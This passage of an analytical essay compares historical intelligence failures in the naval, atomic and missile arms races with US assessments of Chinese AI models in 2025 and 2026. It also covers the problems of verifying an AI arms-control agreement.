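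According to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1909), the official record of the debate, Grey had argued that the declaration did not settle the matter because Germany could build faster even if it did not intend to. He said it could stockpile gun mountings without breaking its word, then speed up if relations got worse. It would also have ten more ships under construction by the end of 1912, and these might appear quickly in the next two years. The Admiralty was more suspicious than Grey because Tirpitz had previously denied ordering any ships early, and its senior admiral, John Fisher, wanted "a large margin against lying".

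Germany was one reason for the July decision. Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, says new dreadnought programmes in Italy and Austria-Hungary also contributed.

The four conditional ships made no difference in the period that had caused the alarm. According to the completion dates in Sondhaus, Britain had 15 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers at the end of March 1912, and none of the four was among them. The German declaration proved accurate. Germany had 13 ships by the end of 1912, or 14 counting the *Blücher*, an intermediate type.

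The false forecast led Britain to order more ships, but those orders did not make Germany build faster, partly because Germany had fixed its programme by law. It kept to its legal timetable of four new ships a year until 1911 and then dropped to two. In May 1909 Tirpitz privately advised that the navy should "stick it out" and hope for better relations.

### The attempt to exchange shipbuilding information

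Grey thought better information could prevent another scare. On 10 March 1909, he suggested that Britain and Germany let each other's naval attachés inspect their shipyards. Germany refused. Sondhaus says Tirpitz wanted to protect the size and quality of his latest designs, not to hide how many ships Germany was building. An inspector sent to count ships would have seen the designs too.

Grey then proposed in Parliament that the two admiralties exchange information directly. Hugh Watson, a new British attaché, promoted the idea in Berlin from August 1910, so eagerly that the Foreign Office reprimanded him for interfering in politics (Seligmann, *Pulling Away from the Precipice*, 2024). In April 1911 Grey told the House of Commons that the German chancellor had accepted the idea (Hansard, 1911), and the Evening Post reported an agreement in principle (*Germany and Britain*, 1911). A year later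 Winston Churchill, by then the minister in charge of the navy, could say only that negotiations were in progress (Hansard, 1912).

The two countries never carried out an exchange. By 1913 Tirpitz was willing to let a British attaché visit German yards, but the Admiralty told the attaché not to go. It may have feared that German officers would expect to visit British yards in return.

An exchange might have corrected the British estimate of how quickly Germany could finish a ship, but it probably would not have ended the rivalry. Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, points out that Britain wanted to remove the German naval threat while Germany wanted a powerful fleet. By the end of 1909 their proposed ratios were close. Tirpitz had offered Britain 15 ships to 10, and the Admiralty wanted 16 to 10. The larger obstacle was that Germany also wanted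 Britain to promise neutrality if another power attacked Germany, and Britain would not abandon its understanding with France.

### The German atomic bomb

Fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb helped start the American bomb project. In August 1939, months after German chemists had discovered nuclear fission, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from mines it had taken over. In 1942 James Conant, one of Roosevelt's senior science advisers, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead. The United States therefore developed several ways of making bomb material at once, because testing them one after another could have delayed the bomb by months. The project cost about $2 billion.

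Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. In 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German physicists continued small-scale reactor research but never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

The Allies also used force against the German nuclear programme, which they overestimated. Norwegian commandos sabotaged a plant at Vemork that made heavy water, which the Germans wanted for their reactor. American bombers later attacked the plant, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying some of the heavy water, killing Norwegian civilians. This supports the view that forecasts can lead to sabotage, but the Allies were already at war with Germany, so fear of starting a war gave them little reason to hold back.

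In late November 1944, the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies to investigate German science, reached Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left in his office there. They showed that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of making one soon. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, could not rule out that the Germans had planted the papers or had another team elsewhere. Alsos removed the remaining doubts in the spring of 1945, when it captured the main German research sites and scientists.

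Work on the American bomb did not slow down. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed up the bomb than after Germany surrendered. By the time of the surrender, the United States had built the factories and spent most of the money. The war with Japan gave officials a new use for the bomb, and some were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

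Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after hearing that Germany had given up on building a bomb. He had joined because he feared that Hitler would get one first. In a 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalled why some colleagues who shared his doubts had stayed. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. He also remembered Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. If Rotblat remembered this correctly after forty years, the project was already directed at the Soviets as well as Germany well before he heard that Germany had given up.

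News that Germany's bomb effort was failing might have had more effect in 1942, before the factories existed. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. (Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the quote to a letter to Roosevelt, but he died in 1945.) Still, British physicists had independently concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, so better intelligence about Germany might have delayed the project rather than prevented it.

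The evidence on safety is less clear. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about Germany helped lead the Manhattan Project to put speed ahead of caution, and they cite Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. But the project's scientists investigated this danger and calculated that it was very unlikely. And they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, so fear of Germany cannot explain the decision to go ahead with the test.

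Germany's ignorance of American progress may have made the race less intense. In August 1945, German physicists held in England at first refused to believe that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, because they thought their own work was ahead. If German leaders had known in 1942 how much the United States was about to spend, they might have tried harder. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public information fits this possibility better than it fits the American case.

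### Sputnik and the first missile forecasts

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. Gresham traces American fears of a missile gap to these two events. Unlike the forecasts of German battleships, the news was true. The Soviet Union had built a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

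Within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the American government created the civilian space agency NASA and a new military research agency, put more money into science education, and sped up its missile programmes. President Eisenhower resisted calls for a much larger military build-up. Accurate news about a rival had clearly increased effort, though some of the money went to schools and civilian research.

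Sputnik showed what the Soviet Union could build, but American analysts still had to estimate how many missiles it would build. In 1957 and 1958 they warned that it could have 500 ICBMs by the early 1960s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such estimates by boasting in 1959 that a single factory had produced 250 missiles in a year. This table gives later forecasts of the number of ICBMs ready to fire. The 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the others from an estimate of September 1961.

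| Forecast | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

In 1960, the American armed services' estimates of Soviet missile numbers differed by a factor of four. The highest came from the Air Force, which would have operated most of the new American missiles, and the lowest came from the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. This suggests that when officials were unsure, they favored estimates that suited their services' budgets, though it does not prove that either side was dishonest.

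The number of Soviet missiles mattered because the United States still relied mainly on bombers. In 1960 analysts described two possible Soviet missile programmes that could severely damage most American bomber bases in one salvo before the end of 1961, according to the *National Intelligence Estimate*, a declassified document from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

The Soviet Union had only about four launchers at its first operational base, Plesetsk, plus those at its Tyuratam test range. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better one. American analysts had again predicted a rival's actions from its capabilities.

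Soviet leaders knew they were behind, and their effort to catch up provides some direct evidence of how a race affects safety. In October 1960 technicians at Tyuratam were repairing a fully fuelled prototype of the new missile when one of its engines fired, killing dozens of people. Among the dead was Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, who had refused to drain the fuel first because he wanted to launch before a national holiday. The holiday deadline explains some of the haste, but the accident shows that a country behind in a weapons race may take serious risks even when its rival mistakenly believes that country is ahead.

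### How photographs closed the gap

From 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union. By April 1960, an American intelligence group had found no operational ICBM site except Tyuratam, although the official forecast was 35 missiles by mid-1960. The planes had covered too little of the country to rule out other sites. The flights ended on 1 May, when the Soviets shot one down. In August the Corona satellite programme recovered its first usable film, and later satellites covered far more ground.

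Finding no missile bases in the Soviet Union was stronger evidence when photographs covered more of the country. Suppose it had ten bases scattered at random among the likely areas. Photographs of a tenth of those areas would miss all ten bases about 35% of the time, but photographs of half the areas would miss them all only once in a thousand times. If there were only one base, photographs of half the areas would still miss it half the time. One photograph can confirm that a rival has missiles, but a government may need to search much of the country before it believes the rival has few or none.

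In June 1961, American agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 long-range missile launchers. By early September, they thought this was probably too high, according to the Office of the Historian. On 21 September, they lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). By then, satellite photographs and other intelligence covered more than half of the areas where the missiles were most likely to be. The agencies kept their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, so America's allies faced a real threat even though the United States had overestimated the danger to itself.

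The Air Force did not accept the new figures. It thought the Soviet Union already had about 50 ICBM launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. A later estimate from the Office of the Historian put the total at only 205 to 235 in mid-1964, a year after the Air Force had expected about 250.

### The American missile build-up

John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that Eisenhower had let the Soviet Union get ahead. Eisenhower doubted this, partly because of the U-2 photographs, but he could not publish them without revealing how the United States had obtained them. The reassuring intelligence may have helped him hold down spending, but because it was secret, it did little to calm voters.

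Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. In March, Kennedy ordered more missile submarines and doubled the country's capacity to produce the Minuteman, a new ICBM. McNamara asked for a review of all the evidence on Soviet missiles the same month, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NIE 11-8-61* (1961). The build-up therefore began before the September estimate, when McNamara already doubted the gap.

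The American buildup continued afterwards. In March 1963, American analysts found no sign that the Soviet Union was trying even to match the American force, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). By mid-1964, the United States had roughly 800 ICBMs, more than three times the estimated Soviet total. It eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, far more than Eisenhower had planned, and 41 missile submarines.

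Better intelligence may still have kept the American missile force smaller. Some Air Force leaders wanted as many as 3,000 Minuteman missiles, and the general in charge of the bombers and ICBMs talked of 10,000. McNamara would have found it much harder to refuse them if the Soviet Union had seemed to have hundreds of missiles. But he also had other reasons to set a limit, including the cost and the growing number of missiles on submarines, which were very hard for the Soviets to attack, so nobody can say how much of the restraint was due to better intelligence.

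Domestic politics seems to have kept the number of Minuteman missiles from falling further. According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), White House advisers thought 450 would be enough. McNamara agreed, but asked for 950 because he believed Congress would attack him for requesting fewer.

In a 1967 speech, McNamara gave a different reason for the American buildup. He said the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, so the United States built up its own forces in case it did. He said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. His argument resembles Grey's about the German navy. Photographs could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but not how many it would decide to build.

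Revealing the truth had another drawback. In October 1961, a senior Pentagon official exposed Khrushchev's bluff by announcing that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union. Many historians think Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba the following year partly because the Soviet Union was weak in ICBMs and these missiles could reach the United States from there. Baliga and Sjöström's model of strategic ambiguity offers a possible explanation, which is that a country that can no longer pretend to be strong may seek real weapons.

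### Why good news had less effect

Leaders can have sensible reasons to respond more strongly to bad news than to good news. A government that thinks having one missile too few is nine times as bad as having one too many should prepare for a number that its rival has only a 10% chance of exceeding. If the rival could have 0 to 200 missiles, with every number equally likely, the government should prepare for 180. If better intelligence narrowed the range to 80–120, it should prepare for 116, although the average forecast is 100 in both cases.

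In this example, more precise information usually reduces the build-up. With perfect information, the government would prepare for 100 missiles on average instead of 180. This supports the view that uncertainty is the greater danger. But intelligence can remove doubt about a rival's present strength while leaving much doubt about its plans, as Grey and McNamara both found. News that a rival is weaker than feared also tends to arrive after the government has placed its orders, and cancelling them would waste money and eliminate jobs.

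Accurate news and false forecasts both drove these build-ups. Britain first responded to early contracts and a German naval law, and the United States to a Soviet rocket. Officials in both countries then made mistaken assumptions about how fast the rival would build, which made the response larger.

The intelligence seems to have started the build-up, but domestic politics and interested parties made it larger and harder to stop. British voters took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and supporters of the ships noted that more than half of a dreadnought's cost went on wages. In June 1912 *The Economist* complained that regular panics had become part of arms makers' business model. Sondhaus argues that domestic concerns dominated the British response. Yet the alarm also convinced people who had nothing to gain from it. Reginald McKenna, Churchill's predecessor at the Admiralty,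 had taken the job expecting to save money, but Seligmann notes that McKenna risked his career to demand more ships. Seligmann also notes that the Admiralty distrusted an arms manufacturer who brought it similar warnings.

Three famous cases are a poor sample. Historians write about them because a government overestimated its rival and built too much, so they are weak evidence of how often that happens. Historians have much less to write about when a government sees reassuring intelligence and quietly decides not to build something. All three cases also involve rich democracies with open archives, and two involve the same country.

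Learning that a rival has more weapons doesn't always lead a state to build more of the same kind. In the later 1960s, American analysts repeatedly underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974. When the Soviet force overtook the American one around 1970, the United States did not add launchers to match it, though it put more warheads on each missile. But seeing what a rival's weapon can do can intensify a race. Stalin's spies had told him about the American atomic bomb project during the war, but he made the Soviet project a top priority only after Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do.

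The comparison with AI is weakest where the historical cases depend on hardware. A navy that orders a battleship because of a false report will have it for twenty years. An AI developer that drops a six-week safety test after a similar report could restore the test for its next model, so learning that a rival is less advanced than feared might have more effect on safety than it had on fleets and arsenals. Data centres are more like battleships, because a government or company that has paid for one has good reason to keep using it even if the feared rival turns out to be far behind.

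## What governments did with assessments of rival AI in 2025 and 2026

In the naval, atomic and missile cases, governments thought a rival was closer to its goal than it was. Americans have both underestimated and overestimated Chinese AI. Until January 2025, many people in Washington thought China was years behind, and by July 2026 some thought it had caught up.

An accurate assessment would have changed much less over that time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), drawing on outside data, found that the best open-weight models, which are now mostly Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months after two years of catching up. A fuller assessment would also have covered how much Chinese progress depended on American technology and what Chinese leaders wanted AI for. But Washington has "fixated" for years on the gap between the two countries' models, according to Chow's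 *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026).

### DeepSeek R1

When the United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, some experts put the American lead at three years or more. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, still put it at two or three years in May 2024. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Anyone could download R1, and its test scores were close to those of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

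A week later, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Donald Trump called it "a wake-up call for our industries". Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

The news about DeepSeek's R1 was true, but, as with the real Sputnik, it should have been less surprising. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek had previewed its own reasoning model in November. R1 followed o1's preview by about four months, so OpenAI had been roughly right when it told officials its lead was four to six months. Perhaps the officials who were surprised thought OpenAI meant its lead over other American companies, or trusted export controls to hold China back.

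R1's low cost caused as much alarm as its performance. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of V3, the model from which it built R1. That figure left out earlier experiments. In an essay that month, Amodei argued that the reported cost was close to what existing trends implied. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, matching an American model that had cost $40 million a year earlier would cost about $10 million, and a slightly weaker model that needed half as much computing power would cost about $5 million.

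Amodei ran a competing company and wanted to keep the export controls, so he had reasons to play down the shock. But in 2024 independent researchers had measured a similar trend, about threefold a year, which would put the expected cost at just under $7 million.

Politicians and companies soon cited R1 to support policies they already favoured. Within ten days, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off cooperation with China on AI. In March OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed "our lead is not wide and is narrowing", and asked for relief from state AI laws. In April a House committee on China called for tighter chip controls, and the administration began to require licences for exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. In July the administration agreed to let sales resume.

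OpenAI's request fits the fear that news of a close rival weakens safety rules. But the company had already opposed a California safety bill in August 2024, months before R1. Two larger changes also came too early for R1 to explain. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Trump revoked an order that had required developers of the most powerful AI to share safety test results with the government. The next day he announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

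R1 may have had a more lasting effect on intelligence gathering. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed agencies to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, and directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

### Kimi K3

In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. It judged the model the most capable from China so far, though still behind the leading American ones. A month later, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. He justified the decision by the benefits to American jobs and taxpayers, though reassuring intelligence might have made it easier.

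Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, caused much more alarm when it came out on 16 July 2026. Chris McGuire wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Moonshot claimed K3 was comparable to the best American models. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. Chow reported that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk, who declared in his own report that China had caught up, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

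A week after the release, the American and British institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of how well K3 could carry out cyberattacks. In one test, ExploitBench, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 achieved none of the most serious kind, which lets an intruder run any program on the target, while the best American models achieved 20 on average.

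In another test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model until then, reached step 11. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so six and seven times.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The test used a simulated network that was easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no active defenders and its designers had built in a way for an attack to succeed.

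The institutes called the study preliminary, and it covered only cyberattacks. They calculated K3's overall score from the 41 ExploitBench tasks alone, so its margin of error is wider than those of other models' scores. Their text gives no estimate in months. McGuire inferred from the assessment that K3 was probably about six months behind in cyber capability, and he put China six to eight months behind overall. Both figures are plausible, but quoting "six months" as the institutes' own finding overstates its certainty.

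The White House had already responded on 22 July, when Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). The White House also said that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House account, according to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026).

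McGuire saw a further sign of distillation in the fact that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. This evidence is suggestive, but a model could also learn the name from conversations with Claude posted online. If both accusations are true, much of K3's capability is derived in tilmanr and Schaeffer's sense, and an American slowdown would slow Moonshot too.

Chow listed three open questions for Washington: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. The administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models. Trump was under pressure because many companies preferred these to more powerful but more expensive American ones, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026). Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia,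 Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter opposing "premature restrictions" on open-weight models.

### Did the assessment calm or harden policy?

The administration later took steps toward both cooperation and restriction. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. In October, the administration ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, a much narrower measure than a general ban. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported the order and Beijing's protest.

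The State Department also sanctioned five Chinese companies that month, for reasons unrelated to K3. It said one of them had benefited from stolen trade secrets in a case involving a former Google engineer (Associated Press, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms*).

Diplomacy alone could explain the restraint, even if the assessment had no effect. Before K3 came out, a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, an American trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). It may have had the same reason to avoid a ban on Chinese models before Xi's visit in September.

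The assessment also gave officials reasons for both policies. K3 was behind the frontier, which was reassuring, but its weak safeguards were a reason to restrict it no matter how far behind it was.

Even the reassuring finding did not necessarily favour restraint. McGuire believed that China was six to eight months behind and increasingly dependent on American technology, and concluded that Washington should cut Chinese companies off from American computing power. Someone who thought China had caught up could recommend the same policy more urgently. A more accurate estimate makes little difference if officials would choose the same policy either way. To find out whether the estimate made a difference here, a historian would need to compare drafts of the proposed restrictions from before and after 23 July.

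The assessment may have influenced Moonshot more than Washington. Although Moonshot was trying to catch up, it said in October that it had made its next model, K3.1 Pro, less able to carry out cyberattacks as a safety measure, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Fears about AI hacking were growing, so criticism of K3's safeguards was at most one reason for the change. K3.1 Pro was still capable of cyberattacks, and in December AISI found that it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks.

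### How the measure changes the message

AISI measures how many months an open model is behind closed ones by finding the closed model with the most similar performance and counting the time between their releases. On 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out 4.3 months earlier, according to Import AI (2026), Clark's newsletter. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed at a level between models from August and November 2025, so it was five to eight months behind.

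AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses such comparisons to estimate a gap of four to seven months. The gap was somewhat longer on multi-step simulated attacks, so CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro was about eight months behind contradicts AISI's less than it seems to.

The estimated lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October 2026 but published its weights only in November. Mythos 5 came out in June, so K3.1 Pro was four months behind by the first date and five by the second. AISI judged in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

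Benchmark percentages make the gap look larger. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the best American models averaged 76%. But GLM-5.2, which came out a month before K3, scored 24%. If the best Chinese score kept rising by eight points a month, it would reach 76% in five or six months. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the example shows how a large difference in scores can amount to a few months of progress.

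Statistical scales are also easy to misread. CAISI uses one on which a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of solving a task. The Decoder described this as ten times the probability, which is impossible if the weaker model already solves half the tasks. A model 400 points stronger would solve 91% of them.

China looks even further behind when measured by computing power. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch tracked, and China about 15%. Epoch had also found that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. If computing power were all that mattered, a fivefold disadvantage would put China about a year behind. Efficient methods, distillation and chips in other countries could explain why Chinese models have been less than a year behind.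 A count of chips inside China would miss any that Moonshot used in Thailand.

| Measure | Result | Impression it gives |
|---|---|---|
| K3's overall rank, July 2026 | Third | China has nearly caught up |
| K3's overall rank, September 2026 | Ninth | China is falling back |
| K3's cyber gap in months, as McGuire read it | About six | China is close behind |
| ExploitBench score | 32% for K3, 76% for the best American models | China is far behind |
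| Share of tracked AI computing power, 2025 | 15% for China, 75% for the United States | China can hardly compete |

Both rankings of K3 come from ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The model fell six places between July and September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. An official could cite the July ranking to argue for urgency or the September one to argue for calm.

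The best measure depends on the decision. A government considering a six-week safety test needs to know the gap in months. A hospital's security staff need to know whether a freely available model can break into their network. Once it can, how far it trails the frontier matters little to them. AISI uses the gap partly as a warning of when dangerous abilities will become available without safeguards, so a small gap is a reason to strengthen defences sooner, whether or not anyone is racing.

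### Which side can see more

American and British officials can probably examine Chinese models more thoroughly than Chinese officials can examine American ones. Once a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run it, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as they like. For their comparison with K3, CAISI and AISI also tested American models with safeguards switched off, an option the developers do not give ordinary users.

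China can still learn a lot from what Western institutions publish. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities before releasing it, and AISI has published evaluations of that model and of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that makes it easier to find security flaws and turn them into weapons. If the distillation charges are true, Chinese companies also know the American models well, because distillation takes hundreds of thousands or millions of queries.

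The American view of Chinese AI also has a large gap. Published weights show which models a Chinese company has chosen to release, but not what it is training, what it keeps for itself or what the state may be doing in secret. A company could also stop publishing its weights once it had a model worth protecting. American plans are easier to follow from abroad because Americans debate them in public. Washington may therefore know more than Beijing about its rival's current models, but less about where its rival's AI is heading.

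### Whether China wants the same thing

A gap between the two countries' best models matters most if both governments want to build the most powerful AI first. Chinese government plans put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but no target for AGI. Chinese leaders have also called for faster development, technological self-reliance and control of the risks. The risks Chen described included political rumours spread through deepfakes, cyberattacks and threats to the country's "ideological security".

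Chinese companies had larger ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. But they planned to spend less than American companies. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged about $53 billion over three years for AI and cloud computing, while four American companies planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025. Export controls limited what Chinese companies could buy, so their lower spending is weak evidence that they were less ambitious.

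All this looks more like Mueller's "fast follower" strategy than a national rush to superintelligence. McGuire, who favours tougher controls, describes China as using every available means to stay six to eight months behind. Public plans cannot rule out a secret project or a later change of course. But an American official who sees only the gap between models could conclude that China is trying to win when it may only be trying to keep up.

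The name of the new US–China talks could cause a similar mistake. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both names refer to the same subject, because Trump dislikes the term AI and has renamed it super intelligence. A Chinese analyst who didn't know this might conclude that superintelligence had become official American policy.

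The two governments also agreed to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Before Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

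These measures address uncertainty without limiting how fast either country develops AI. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Sharing test methods would mainly help both governments understand the dangers of their own models. It would reveal less about who was ahead, so even officials worried about exposing their country's position might accept it. The October restrictions did not end the talks. China's commerce ministry protested against them but, in the same statement, urged Washington to make good use of the dialogue.

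### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of overall AI progress have been more clearly biased than estimates of China's position. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

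Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected faster progress than most people, but even he predicted a best score of only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 94% by September.

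With more accurate forecasts in early 2025, governments would therefore have expected powerful AI sooner. In Powell's model of preventive war, news of a faster shift in power is dangerous. But governments would also have had longer to prepare. The United States and China agreed on their channel for AI incidents only in September 2026, and officials who had foreseen the pace of progress might have started work on it a year earlier.

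The superforecasters' revenue estimate was at least five months too late, about as long as the American lead in models. Revenue is a poor measure of capability, but the comparison suggests that a government could lose as much preparation time by misjudging the pace of AI as by misjudging China.

It would be risky to assume the next 18 months will bring the same error. Many of these forecasts depended on the same trends, so one surprise could make hundreds of them wrong at once. Forecasters who have just learned they were too cautious may also overcorrect.

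Todd's results also make it harder to decide whom to believe, because company leaders came closest despite their strong interest in exaggerating progress. OpenAI's estimate of its lead in 2024 was also about right. A government that ignored companies because of their interests would have had a worse picture of AI in this period. A government could instead ask companies to predict specific results, such as scores on tests they do not control, and record how often they were right.

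## Whether rivals can see enough to keep an agreement without being exposed by it

A government with an accurate estimate of its rival's AI capabilities could try to negotiate a slowdown on both sides, as many people who want better forecasts hope. It would then need to know whether the rival was keeping the agreement. An estimate of capabilities may not show this, and the rival may have good reasons not to let anyone check.

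Each side can forecast the other's capabilities without an agreement. CAISI, for example, can test a Chinese model without China's permission, and doing so places no obligation on China. To verify an agreement, the two sides first have to settle what it covers and who may inspect. They also need to catch violations early. A forecast that is right 70% of the time is often useful, but inspections that find 70% of secret training runs may be useless if they find them six months late, because the cheater could already have won.

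### Too little to trust, too much to be safe

States seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides could save money by keeping the same balance with fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. An agreement has to make each side's weapons visible enough to reveal cheating, but not so visible that the other side could use what it learns to attack. Often no level of openness meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. Those rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

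Suppose inspectors see some share of each state's weapons programme, and their chance of catching a cheat equals that share. A state that cheats gains 30 if it isn't caught and loses 20 if it is, because the agreement then collapses. Inspectors have to see at least 60% of the programme, since at any lower share a state would expect to gain by cheating.

What inspectors see could also help the other side choose targets. Suppose a surprise attack's chance of success equals the share that inspectors have seen, and the attacker gains 40 from a success but loses 20 from any attack. Attacking is then worthwhile once inspectors have seen more than 50%. Inspectors must see at least 60% to prevent cheating but no more than 50% to prevent an attack, so no inspection plan works, even if both states would prefer the agreement to an arms race.

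Changing the numbers can open a gap between the two limits. If sanctions raised the penalty for getting caught from 20 to 45, inspectors would need to see only 40%. If the states protected their sites well enough to halve the success rate of attacks, even complete openness would not make an attack worthwhile. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend for American AI could therefore make inspections easier to accept, while deterring rivals by threatening sabotage would make them harder to accept.

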